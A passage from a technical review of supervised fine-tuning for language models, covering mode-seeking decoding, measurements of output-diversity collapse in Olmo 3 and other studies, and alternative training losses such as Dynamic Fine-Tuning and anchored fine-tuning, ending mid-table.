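Raising the mode's probability above one half is enough to guarantee that greedy decoding finds it, unlike in the example with tokens A and B.

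$C_{\text{cov}}$ can be very large for long answers. If each of 200 tokens in the most probable answer has a probability of 0.95, finding that answer takes about 28,500 draws on average. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their results for answers that are nearly the most probable, which need less coverage, and show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage for some classes of models. But all these theorems are about finding probable answers. Huang and colleagues state openly that they assume probable answers are good, and the empty translations show that this assumption can fail badly.

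Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per prompt, too few to find the mode of a long answer. In every pairing of model and task, the most likely of the 50 was right more often than a single sample at temperature 1. In the conference version's results for seven models on six tasks, the most likely sample beat greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 pairings and lost in 18, with a median relative gain in accuracy of only 1.6 per cent. Compared with greedy decoding, choosing the most likely sample more than doubled one model's accuracy on college physics but lowered its accuracy on college biology by 15 per cent.

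They give two reasons for the losses. When a model was weak at a task, its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were good. Choosing the most probable answer also favoured short answers, which have fewer token probabilities to multiply and leave less room for reasoning. Adjusting for length or choosing the most common final answer generally brought larger gains.

As further support, they show that correct answers have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every pairing. But that comparison pools answers to different prompts, and Zenn and Geiping's results show that such a link can exist without helping to choose among answers to the same prompt. The consistent gain over plain sampling is stronger evidence because it came from choosing among answers to one prompt at a time.

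Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models in four model-task pairings that had looked promising. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions). Both columns give the relative change in accuracy from greedy decoding of the starting model.

| Model and task | Likeliest of 50, no training | After SFT on the likeliest of 50 |
|---|---|---|
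| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | +9.9% | +19.2% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, GSM8K | +4.1% | +1.8% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, ProntoQA | +3.2% | +12.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +26.1% | +8.9% |

Plain samples from the fine-tuned models were more accurate than greedy outputs from the starting models in all four pairings, even though the fine-tuning used no human demonstrations. These gains are probably optimistic, since the team chose promising pairings, tuned the training settings and reported the best checkpoint. The gains do not closely follow the first column, although they should if SFT simply reproduced the selected answers. Different test questions or the choice of checkpoint may explain part of the difference, but fine-tuning may also have changed something else, such as how consistently the models formatted their answers.

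Zenn and Geiping ran a similar test with pretrained Qwen3 models. They fine-tuned the models on high-probability answers to half of a benchmark's prompts and tested them on the other half. Results often improved in mathematics, where more probable answers were more often correct, and were mixed elsewhere. Outside mathematics, answers sampled at an ordinary low temperature often made better training data than answers from the more elaborate sharpening methods.

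Two later papers limit the case for strong sharpening. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the gains vary greatly between tasks and depend on a useful signal in the starting model. It also finds that simple selection among samples achieves much of the benefit that earlier work credited to a more complex sampling method. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines conflicts between sharpening and voting. In the example with six wordings, a vote over unsharpened samples picks the good answer by 0.6 to 0.3, but at a temperature of 0.5 the mediocre reply wins by 0.56 to 0.38. The paper proposes changing the sharpening so that it preserves the support a vote needs.

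In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, mild sharpening, which raised whole-answer probabilities to the power 1.5 (equivalent to a temperature of about 0.67), increased pass@k. The model more often produced some correct lines of reasoning that were rare at temperature 1. Stronger sharpening lowered pass@k again, though the strongest settings gave the highest accuracy on a single answer.

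## Measurements of how narrow outputs become after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can narrow a model's output distribution itself, whereas lowering the temperature narrows outputs only during sampling. A marked fall in variety is often called diversity collapse. Narrowing helps when it shifts probability from wrong answers to good ones, but if the lost probability came from correct answers, the model has merely become repetitive, and drawing several samples helps less than it did before fine-tuning.

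A simple measure of narrowness is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$\mathrm{Coll}(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2.$$

The worked example from the opening section shows how little this number reveals without a baseline and a measure of quality.

| | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
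| Demonstrations, and a perfect fit to them | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| A better model | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.82 |
| A worse model | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.46 |

A model that fits the demonstrations perfectly is exactly as varied as they are and less varied than the pretrained model. The better model is far less varied than either, and the worse model is as varied as the demonstrations, although most of its answers are bad.

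### Olmo 3 before and after SFT

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released a checkpoint after each stage of training, so outsiders can see which stage made the models' outputs less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

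Two of the model lines went through SFT. For the Think line, developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, they fine-tuned the Think SFT model on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written-out reasoning. Both lines then went through direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

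The study's main measure is semantic diversity, the average cosine distance between pairs of answers after a separate network turns each one into a vector representing its meaning. It is near 0 when the answers all mean the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning first and measured only the final answers. The changes below are expressed as shares of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

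| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

SFT accounts for the whole net loss in the Think line and a little over half of it in the Instruct line. The 38 per cent figure compares the Instruct model with the pretrained model, but Instruct training started from a model that had already lost 62 per cent. The second round of SFT, which used the same loss function on a different dataset, therefore made outputs more varied. On the median task, it restored 40 per cent of the variety that the first round had removed.

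Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These models kept 93 per cent of the original diversity, but their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed between 50 and 61 per cent, close to the pretrained model's 56.

The sampling temperature of 0.6 probably makes the losses look larger than they would at temperature 1. Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers and fine-tuning shifts their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance that two samples differ falls from 0.50 to 0.32, a loss of 36 per cent. At 0.6, it falls from 0.50 to 0.16, a loss of 67 per cent. The team also sampled the pretrained model at temperature 1 and found that the lower temperature had reduced its diversity by only 11 per cent. That check did not cover the fine-tuned models, which a low temperature can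 affect more because their distributions are more peaked.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowness by making the Think models answer directly. They conclude that diversity did not recover and that the narrowing is therefore in the model's parameters. Their results support this on most of the tasks, but not on summarization. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, the Think model after SFT had a diversity of 0.083 with reasoning and 0.249 without it, close to the pretrained model's 0.279. The summaries written without reasoning were also worse, with an AI judge preferring them to the reference summary 56 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent with reasoning.

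### Lost errors and lost good answers

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in diversity came from losing wrong answers and how much was genuine narrowing. They measured diversity among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones alone. If all the lost variety came from wrong answers, diversity among correct answers would stay the same, so they used the share of the fall that remains among correct answers as their estimate of genuine narrowing.

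By the paper's estimate, genuine narrowing accounted for 83.4 per cent of the fall in diversity on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints. The share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, another programming test. These figures cover post-training as a whole. The same calculation for SFT alone, using the paper's values for individual checkpoints, gives higher shares.

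| | IFEval: all answers | IFEval: correct only | MBPP: all answers | MBPP: correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| Think after SFT | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.058 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Share of the fall that persists, Think | | 97% | | 66% |
| Share of the fall that persists, Instruct | | 92% | | 54% |

SFT thus removed variety among correct answers on both tests, and on MBPP it also removed errors. On IFEval, however, a badly written answer can count as correct if it meets a word limit, so some of the variety that SFT removed there may have come from low-quality answers.

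Another weakness of the split is that diversity among correct answers can be measured only for prompts with at least two correct answers. On MBPP the pretrained model was right in about a fifth of attempts, so its average covers fewer problems than the fine-tuned models' averages, and probably easier ones. The distance between answers also doesn't measure how much probability moved. Accuracy and pass@16 are more direct evidence of that.

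The pretrained model solved 56 per cent of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, and the Think model solved about 92 per cent after SFT. Yet every model in the study, including the pretrained one, solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts. A model with a 56 per cent chance on every problem would solve almost all of them in 16 attempts, so the pretrained model must have solved some problems reliably and many only some of the time, with almost no chance on about one in twenty. SFT made the model reliable on the problems it had solved only some of the time, but added few that it could not already solve within 16 attempts.

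The same comparison for four other tests gives the following, with accuracy on one attempt before the slash and pass@16 after it.

| Test | Pretrained | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition algebra | 50% / 76% | 76% / 79% | 56% / 83% |
| MBPP | 24% / 54% | 41% / 54% | 32% / 55% |
| IFEval | 45% / 74% | 78% / 91% | 79% / 91% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% / 29% | 10% / 22% | 9% / 24% |

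In the first three rows, SFT raised the share of good answers relative to the pretrained model, and pass@16 stayed the same or rose. Losing variety among correct answers had little effect on pass@16, which requires only one correct answer in 16 attempts. Some of the gains on algebra and IFEval may come from memorization, since 8 to 10 per cent of the text in those tests also appeared in the Think training data, compared with about 1 per cent or less for MBPP and GSM8K.

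TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the exception. SFT removed 66 per cent of the Think model's semantic diversity on this benchmark without improving accuracy. Pass@16 fell by 7 points, which means that on some questions the model lost correct answers it used to give occasionally.

Narrower outputs also reduce the benefit of repeated sampling. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, to 80 per cent, but raised the finished Think model's by only 0.4 points. Voting adds little when the samples agree. In story writing, an AI judge preferred the Think model's stories after SFT to those of the pretrained model in 97 per cent of comparisons, but their semantic diversity was 56 per cent lower. No one checked how many of the kinds of story that disappeared were good.

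All these results use the pretrained model as the baseline. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the two teachers' answers were, so their study cannot show whether SFT made the model's outputs less varied than its demonstrations.

### Comparing a model's variety with its demonstrators'

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, made that comparison with human demonstrators. They use the collision ratio,

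$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Coll}(\pi)}{\mathrm{Coll}(q)},$$

where $q$ is the demonstrator, here a population of people, and $\pi$ the model. A ratio of 1 means that the model repeats itself exactly as often as two people agree. A ratio of 2 means that it has half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than the people it imitates. In the worked example, the perfect fit has a ratio of 1, and the better model, with its 0.9 on the good answer, has a ratio of 1.8.

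Their main theorem links this to the quantity that SFT minimises:

$$\big|\mathrm{Coll}(\pi) - \mathrm{Coll}(q)\big| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

A collision involves two independent draws, so its probability under the model and under the demonstrator can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of draws. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The KL divergence for pairs is twice that for a single draw, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-draw KL divergence. The proof also works if a graded similarity between 0 and 1 replaces exact agreement.

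A model that fits its demonstrator closely enough therefore cannot be much narrower or much more varied than the demonstrator. But the fit has to be very close. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. That bound is informative for a survey question where two people agree 40 per cent of the time. If they agree only 1 per cent of the time, it allows the model's collision probability to be 11 times the demonstrator's. Above a KL divergence of 1, which long answers can easily exceed, the bound rules nothing out. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no usable number for their programming experiment.

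What happens with limited data depends on three terms. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model fitted to a random sample of demonstrations and $b$ its average error, meaning the mean of $\hat\pi$ over many such samples minus $q$. Treating distributions as lists of probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Coll}(\hat\pi)] - \mathrm{Coll}(q) = \mathrm{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\, q \cdot b.$$

The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards narrowness. For example, two flips of a fair coin match half the time, but a model that copies the frequencies in $n$ observed flips has an expected collision probability of $1/2 + 1/(2n)$. A model fitted to one flip always repeats that result, and with ten flips the expected collision probability is 55 per cent. Averaged over possible sets of flips, the model's predicted probabilities are correct, but its collision probability is too high.

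The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model still gives too little probability to the most common human answers, as happens when it starts from nearly even probabilities. The term can then outweigh the others and leave the model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small transformers on artificial languages and found both too much and too little variety, but too much appeared only in one of the two languages, at the smallest sample sizes. They conclude that SFT has no built-in tendency toward either error. Their results are compatible with that, although too little variety was more common.

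### Surveys and programs

The first human data came from three large opinion surveys. Skobelev and colleagues used four small models already trained to follow instructions. Each prompt described a kind of respondent (by decade, age, sex, region and so on) and asked a survey question with lettered options. They fine-tuned each model on sets of real answers ranging in size from 8 to 4.7 million, always for three epochs. The table gives median collision ratios on the American General Social Survey.

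| Model | Before SFT | Highest after SFT on any amount of data | After SFT on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave much less varied answers than the public. With more than roughly 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level of variety on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer examples risks reducing variety. Qwen3.5-2B began with the right amount, lost more than half of it on a small dataset, and then recovered.

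The models matched the amount of variety in people's answers and also spread their answers over similar options. The median total variation distance between the models' answers and people's fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11 after fine-tuning. The ratios were also close to 1 for respondents left out of training. Opinion questions have no right answers, so this experiment tests how well the models fit the demonstrators, not the quality of their outputs.

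The second dataset was CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Two complete programs are almost never identical, so the team converted each program into a tree of its operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. They fine-tuned the same four models on Python solutions that had passed the contest's tests, then sampled 32 programs per problem at temperature 1.

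| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid Python before | Valid Python after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |

The two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's at first and became less varied after fine-tuning, while Gemma 3's became more varied and Gemma 2's hardly changed. The human programs all worked, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of their variety may come from incorrect programs. The starting ratio for Qwen3.5-4B is also uncertain because it is based only on the one in seven programs that were valid.

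### Training for many epochs

Developers have often trained past the point where the held-out loss is lowest. In the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the held-out loss of their supervised fine-tuned models began to rise after one epoch. They trained for 16 epochs because further training improved both human ratings and the scores of a model trained to predict those ratings. A rising held-out loss means that the model is moving away from the demonstrator's distribution, which weakens the collision bound. Higher ratings don't rule out a loss of variety, because people who rate one answer at a time would not notice it.

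In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 worked solutions to rephrased mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising during training, but pass@4 and pass@32, the shares of problems solved at least once in 4 or 32 attempts, peaked much earlier and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2021, in the paper that introduced GSM8K. The decline is relative to an earlier checkpoint of the same run, so it does not imply that long training left the models worse than before fine-tuning.

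They drew 100 solutions to each test problem from the Gemma model. As training went on, the solutions had fewer different final answers, fewer different sequences of arithmetic, and less variety in meaning. The model was converging on one line of reasoning per problem, so its success rate on each problem moved towards 1 if that reasoning was right and towards 0 if it was wrong.

As in the earlier graph task, accuracy can rise while pass@k falls if success improves on most problems and worsens on a few. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that shows the effect of such unevenness. With $e$ the average error rate and $v$ the variance of the success rate across problems,

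$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - (e^2 + v)^{k/2}, \qquad k \ge 2,$$

so a lower average error can fail to raise this ceiling if success becomes more uneven.

They suggest that the likely mechanism is a known property of simple classifiers. When a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, gradient descent enlarges its weights indefinitely, because each increase makes the training labels slightly more probable. Its predicted probabilities also approach 0 and 1 on new examples, some of which it gets wrong. A language model that has almost memorized its demonstrations may become overconfident in the same way.

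Averaging the parameters of the latest checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch avoided the loss of pass@k, and both pass@1 and pass@k rose as training continued. Sampling the ordinary fine-tuned model at a higher temperature restored some variety but lowered accuracy, and its pass@k never reached that of the averaged model. Fine-tuning also harmed pass@k less on a larger and broader dataset. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for five epochs on 114,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its pass@32 rose more slowly as training went on but did not fall.

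*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* tracked two coding models from 1.0 to 5.8 epochs of SFT and includes a case where narrowing did no harm until reinforcement learning. It measured entropy only on the first token of the answer.

| | Qwen, 1.0 epochs | Qwen, 5.8 epochs | DeepSeek, 1.0 epochs | DeepSeek, 5.8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after SFT | 0.227 | 0.120 | 0.399 | 0.185 |
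| Pass@1 after SFT | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| Pass@10 after SFT | 0.663 | 0.700 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Pass@10 after reinforcement learning | 0.597 | 0.553 | 0.841 | 0.875 |

Entropy roughly halved in both models, but pass@10 rose slightly. In the Qwen model, even pass@64 stayed between 0.90 and 0.93 at every depth. The longer-trained Qwen model scored lower only after reinforcement learning, and the gap of 0.04 in the final evaluation is far smaller than the gap between the best scores during training. The DeepSeek model showed no harm.

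The paper's explanation is that the reinforcement learning method draws eight answers to a problem and compares their rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. With a success rate of $p$, that happens with probability $(1-p)^8 + p^8$, which exceeds one half when $p$ is below 0.083. The longest-trained Qwen model's success rate fell to 0.02 during reinforcement learning, at which 85 per cent of the groups of eight provide no information. DeepSeek's success rate stayed well above 0.083.

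This explains why the Qwen model could not recover, but not why it fell. It started at 0.187, further above the threshold than the one-epoch model, which started at 0.151 and did not collapse. Low entropy may be the reason. Across 15 runs, lower entropy was associated with worse results (a rank correlation of 0.69 between entropy and the best pass@10), but more epochs of SFT also change other things in a model.

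### Which explanations fit the data?

The Olmo and survey results seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. Olmo's outputs became less varied than the pretrained model's, while the survey models came close to the variety of their demonstrators. Both can happen in the same training run, as they do with the perfect fit in the worked example.

Whether diversity rises or falls can also depend on how it is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct word sequences, SFT raised the diversity score of the Think model's stories from 0.23 to 0.73. But diversity fell sharply when they compared the meanings of the same stories.

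Differences in measurement cannot fully explain these results, because pass@k fell within single training runs and Qwen3.5-2B lost variety on small surveys. One possible explanation is that most fine-tuning sets show only one answer to each prompt. The survey and CodeNet data were exceptions, with at least 60 respondents for each survey prompt in the evaluation and an average of nearly 600 accepted Python programs per CodeNet problem.

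In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested this explanation directly with noughts and crosses and three variants of it. A program can solve these games completely, so the set of best moves in any position is known. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on two datasets with the same positions and the same number of training examples. One dataset showed a single best move for each position, and the other showed all of them. They then sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game.

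Training on a single move per position raised accuracy but sharply cut variety. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, it almost always played the same move in a given position, even when others were equally good. A reasoning model trained on all the best moves was about as accurate on training positions as one trained on single moves, and it kept substantially more variety in every game. It also kept more variety on new positions, with competitive accuracy. Without written reasoning, training on all the best moves still preserved more variety but often lowered accuracy.

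On positions from the training data, narrow outputs fit the single demonstrated move well, but a model can play well without being so narrow. Sha and colleagues compared the variety of their models' moves with the greatest variety possible at each level of accuracy and found that much of the lost variety was not needed for accuracy. The loss often came early, before the model played well, so the model was also settling on bad moves.

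This is the best-supported explanation for real narrowing, because the experiment varied the number of demonstrated answers while keeping the positions and the amount of data fixed. However, the evidence comes from one model and very small games. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model may learn from similar prompts that several answers are possible, even if it sees only one answer to each prompt.

There is also evidence that repeated epochs narrow outputs, mainly on small datasets. Dang and colleagues saw pass@k fall within a run while the data stayed the same, and coverage in the graph task also fell late in training. But after three epochs on large surveys, outputs were as varied as human answers, and nearly six epochs did not reduce the coding models' pass@10. No experiment here varied both the number of epochs and the number of answers per prompt, so their separate effects are unknown.

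The Olmo figures are weaker evidence than they first appear that narrow teachers caused the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues advise against taking demonstrations from only one or two models when variety matters, and the recovery in the Instruct line fits that advice. But the second round of SFT also changed the prompts and the answer format, and it began from a different model. Sampling 16 answers per prompt from the teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on the same 15 tasks would help show whether the Think model's narrowness came from them or from the training itself. If the teachers' answers were as alike as the Think model's, SFT copied their narrowness, and if they were much more varied, the training caused the loss.

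## Experiments that replace or reweight the likelihood objective

Poor demonstrations, a single answer per prompt and repeated epochs can all make a fine-tuned model worse, and none of these problems comes from the loss. If the likelihood loss also makes the model worse, changing the loss while keeping the demonstrations the same should produce better answers. Since 2025 several teams have tried this, mostly by changing how much weight the loss gives each token.

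### How hard each token pulls

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of a demonstration. The gradient of the SFT loss on that token is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

A training step moves the parameters in the direction that raises $p$, the model's probability for a demonstration token, and scales the move by $1/p$. This factor is about 1.1 for a token with $p = 0.9$ and 100 for a token with $p = 0.01$, so the least probable tokens in the demonstration get the most weight.

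Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, read this factor as a flaw. They rewrite the gradient as if the model were learning by reinforcement from its own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here the model receives a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration $y^*$ exactly and 0 for any other answer, and the objective divides this reward by the model's probability of giving that answer. If the demonstration has probability 0.01, the model samples it once in 100 tries on average, and its reward is multiplied by 100. They argue that these very large weights make training unstable and cause the model to overfit rare exact matches.

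But the problem is smaller than the factor $1/p$ suggests. A model computes $p$ from a raw score for each token, and when $p$ is small, raising the token's score changes $p$ very little. The derivative of $p$ with respect to that score is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the score has magnitude $(1/p) \cdot p(1-p) = 1 - p$, which never exceeds 1.

| | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.01$ |
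|---|---|---|
| Factor on the gradient of $p$, SFT | 1.1 | 100 |
| Factor on the gradient of $p$, loss multiplied by $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Pull on the token's raw score, SFT | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Pull on the token's raw score, loss multiplied by $p$ | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

In SFT, an unexpected token has about ten times as much effect on the scores as an expected one, not ninety times. Multiplying the loss by $p$ reverses this, giving the expected token about nine times as much effect as the unexpected one.

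### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, proposed by Wu and colleagues, changes standard fine-tuning only by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. The training program treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient. The multiplier cancels the $1/p$ factor in the gradient of $\log p$, so the model maximises $p$ instead of $\log p$.

They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems, and tested them on five sets of harder problems. The figures are percentage accuracy, averaged over 16 samples per problem.

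| Model | Before | SFT | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

SFT raised every model's average score, but it made the Qwen models worse on some of the hardest test sets. On olympiad problems, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.9 per cent before fine-tuning, 12.6 per cent after SFT and 27.1 per cent after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also scored higher than SFT at each of four learning rates, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gap.

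Better demonstrations helped about as much as the new loss did. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, after removing the incorrect ones, ordinary SFT reached 29.2 per cent and Dynamic Fine-Tuning reached 38.2 per cent. These runs lasted three epochs instead of one, so the comparison between datasets is rough.

The theory behind the method explains its success less well than the results suggest. The reinforcement argument applies to whole answers, and a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of only $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Multiplying the loss by such a small number nearly stops training. When Wu and colleagues tried it, accuracy stayed at 15.8 per cent, close to the model's starting accuracy. Only the version that weights each token separately worked, and the derivation does not favour that version.

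A simpler account starts from what the new loss rewards. Suppose data are unlimited and the model can represent any distribution. The average probability it gives to the demonstrator's next token is

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\pi(v),$$

which is linear in $\pi$, so the maximum puts everything on the demonstrator's most common token. In the worked example with one-token answers, SFT ends at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while maximising $p$ ends at 1, 0 and 0. If six wordings shared the good 0.6, it would end with the mediocre stock reply every time. A perfectly fitted model of this kind, sampled at temperature 1, writes exactly what a perfectly fitted SFT model writes under greedy decoding. It can therefore beat its demonstrations, and even its best demonstrator, under the same conditions as a majority vote, and it fails under the same conditions too.

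This matters for the results because Wu and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 1. The SFT models' outputs therefore included improbable tokens that a lower temperature would have removed, and earlier experiments found that lower temperatures usually help in mathematics. The comparison omits the natural baseline for Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which is the SFT model decoded greedily. Some of Dynamic Fine-Tuning's 14-point lead on the Qwen models may be a gain that the SFT models could also have achieved at a lower temperature.

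Their measurements of token probabilities support this. SFT raised the probabilities of training tokens overall, especially the lowest ones. Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushed many probabilities towards 1 and others towards 0, the latter mostly for commas and words such as "the" and "let". Ignoring one author's punctuation does not hurt a model's mathematics, but ignoring an unexpected token does hurt when that token is a fact. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from search users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1.

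### Drift, and an anchor against it

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in medicine and traced it to drift, as training on medical questions with Dynamic Fine-Tuning moved the model's distribution far from the pretrained model's. They describe a feedback loop in which demonstrations that are already probable under the model get more weight, which makes them more probable still, until training relies on a shrinking part of the data.

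Their remedy adds a penalty for leaving the pretrained model $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$L_{\text{anchored}} = L_{\text{dynamic}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

The penalty is a reverse KL divergence. They tested the new loss with Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice medical questions and with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
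|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with the penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored Fine-Tuning | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

After training on 10,000 medical examples with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the model scored 29.2 (26.0 in another of the paper's tables), which was worse than before training. The anchored version gained more than ten points. The anchoring penalty did not help ordinary SFT, so the benefit comes from combining it with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The anchor made less difference in mathematics, and with 30,000 examples Dynamic Fine-Tuning did slightly better without it, at 27.7 per cent against 27.2.

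In medicine, more data narrowed the anchored method's lead over SFT from 8.7 points to 4.3. It also moved Dynamic Fine-Tuning from last place to ahead of SFT, which one would not expect from the feedback loop. In a smaller programming test, Llama-2-7B scored 20.3 per cent before fine-tuning, 26.4 after SFT, 19.8 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 27.0 with the anchored method, barely above SFT.

### Models that know the subject and models that don't

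Whether likelihood is the wrong loss in general, or only for a model that already knows the subject, is the question that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, set out to answer. They placed both losses in one family,

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated token. The loss $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$ approaches the SFT loss, $-\log p$, as $\alpha$ approaches 0. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The gradient on the token's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.91 for $\alpha = 10$. The paper's term for losses that favour already probable tokens is "prior-leaning", where the prior is the model's distribution before fine-tuning.

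The family also has a simple reading in terms of temperature. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the best unrestricted model is

$$\pi(v) \propto q(v)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is the demonstrator's distribution at a temperature of $1 - \alpha$. A loss with $\alpha = 0.5$ thus aims at the same distribution as a perfect SFT fit sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The choice of loss is partly a choice of how much to sharpen.

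Li and colleagues measured a model's prior knowledge of a subject by the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. They compared the losses on mathematics, medicine and puzzles that require reading a word drawn in text characters. Pretraining data hardly cover such puzzles. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Subject and model | Average $p$ before | Pretrained | SFT loss | $1 - p$ |
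|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.8 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
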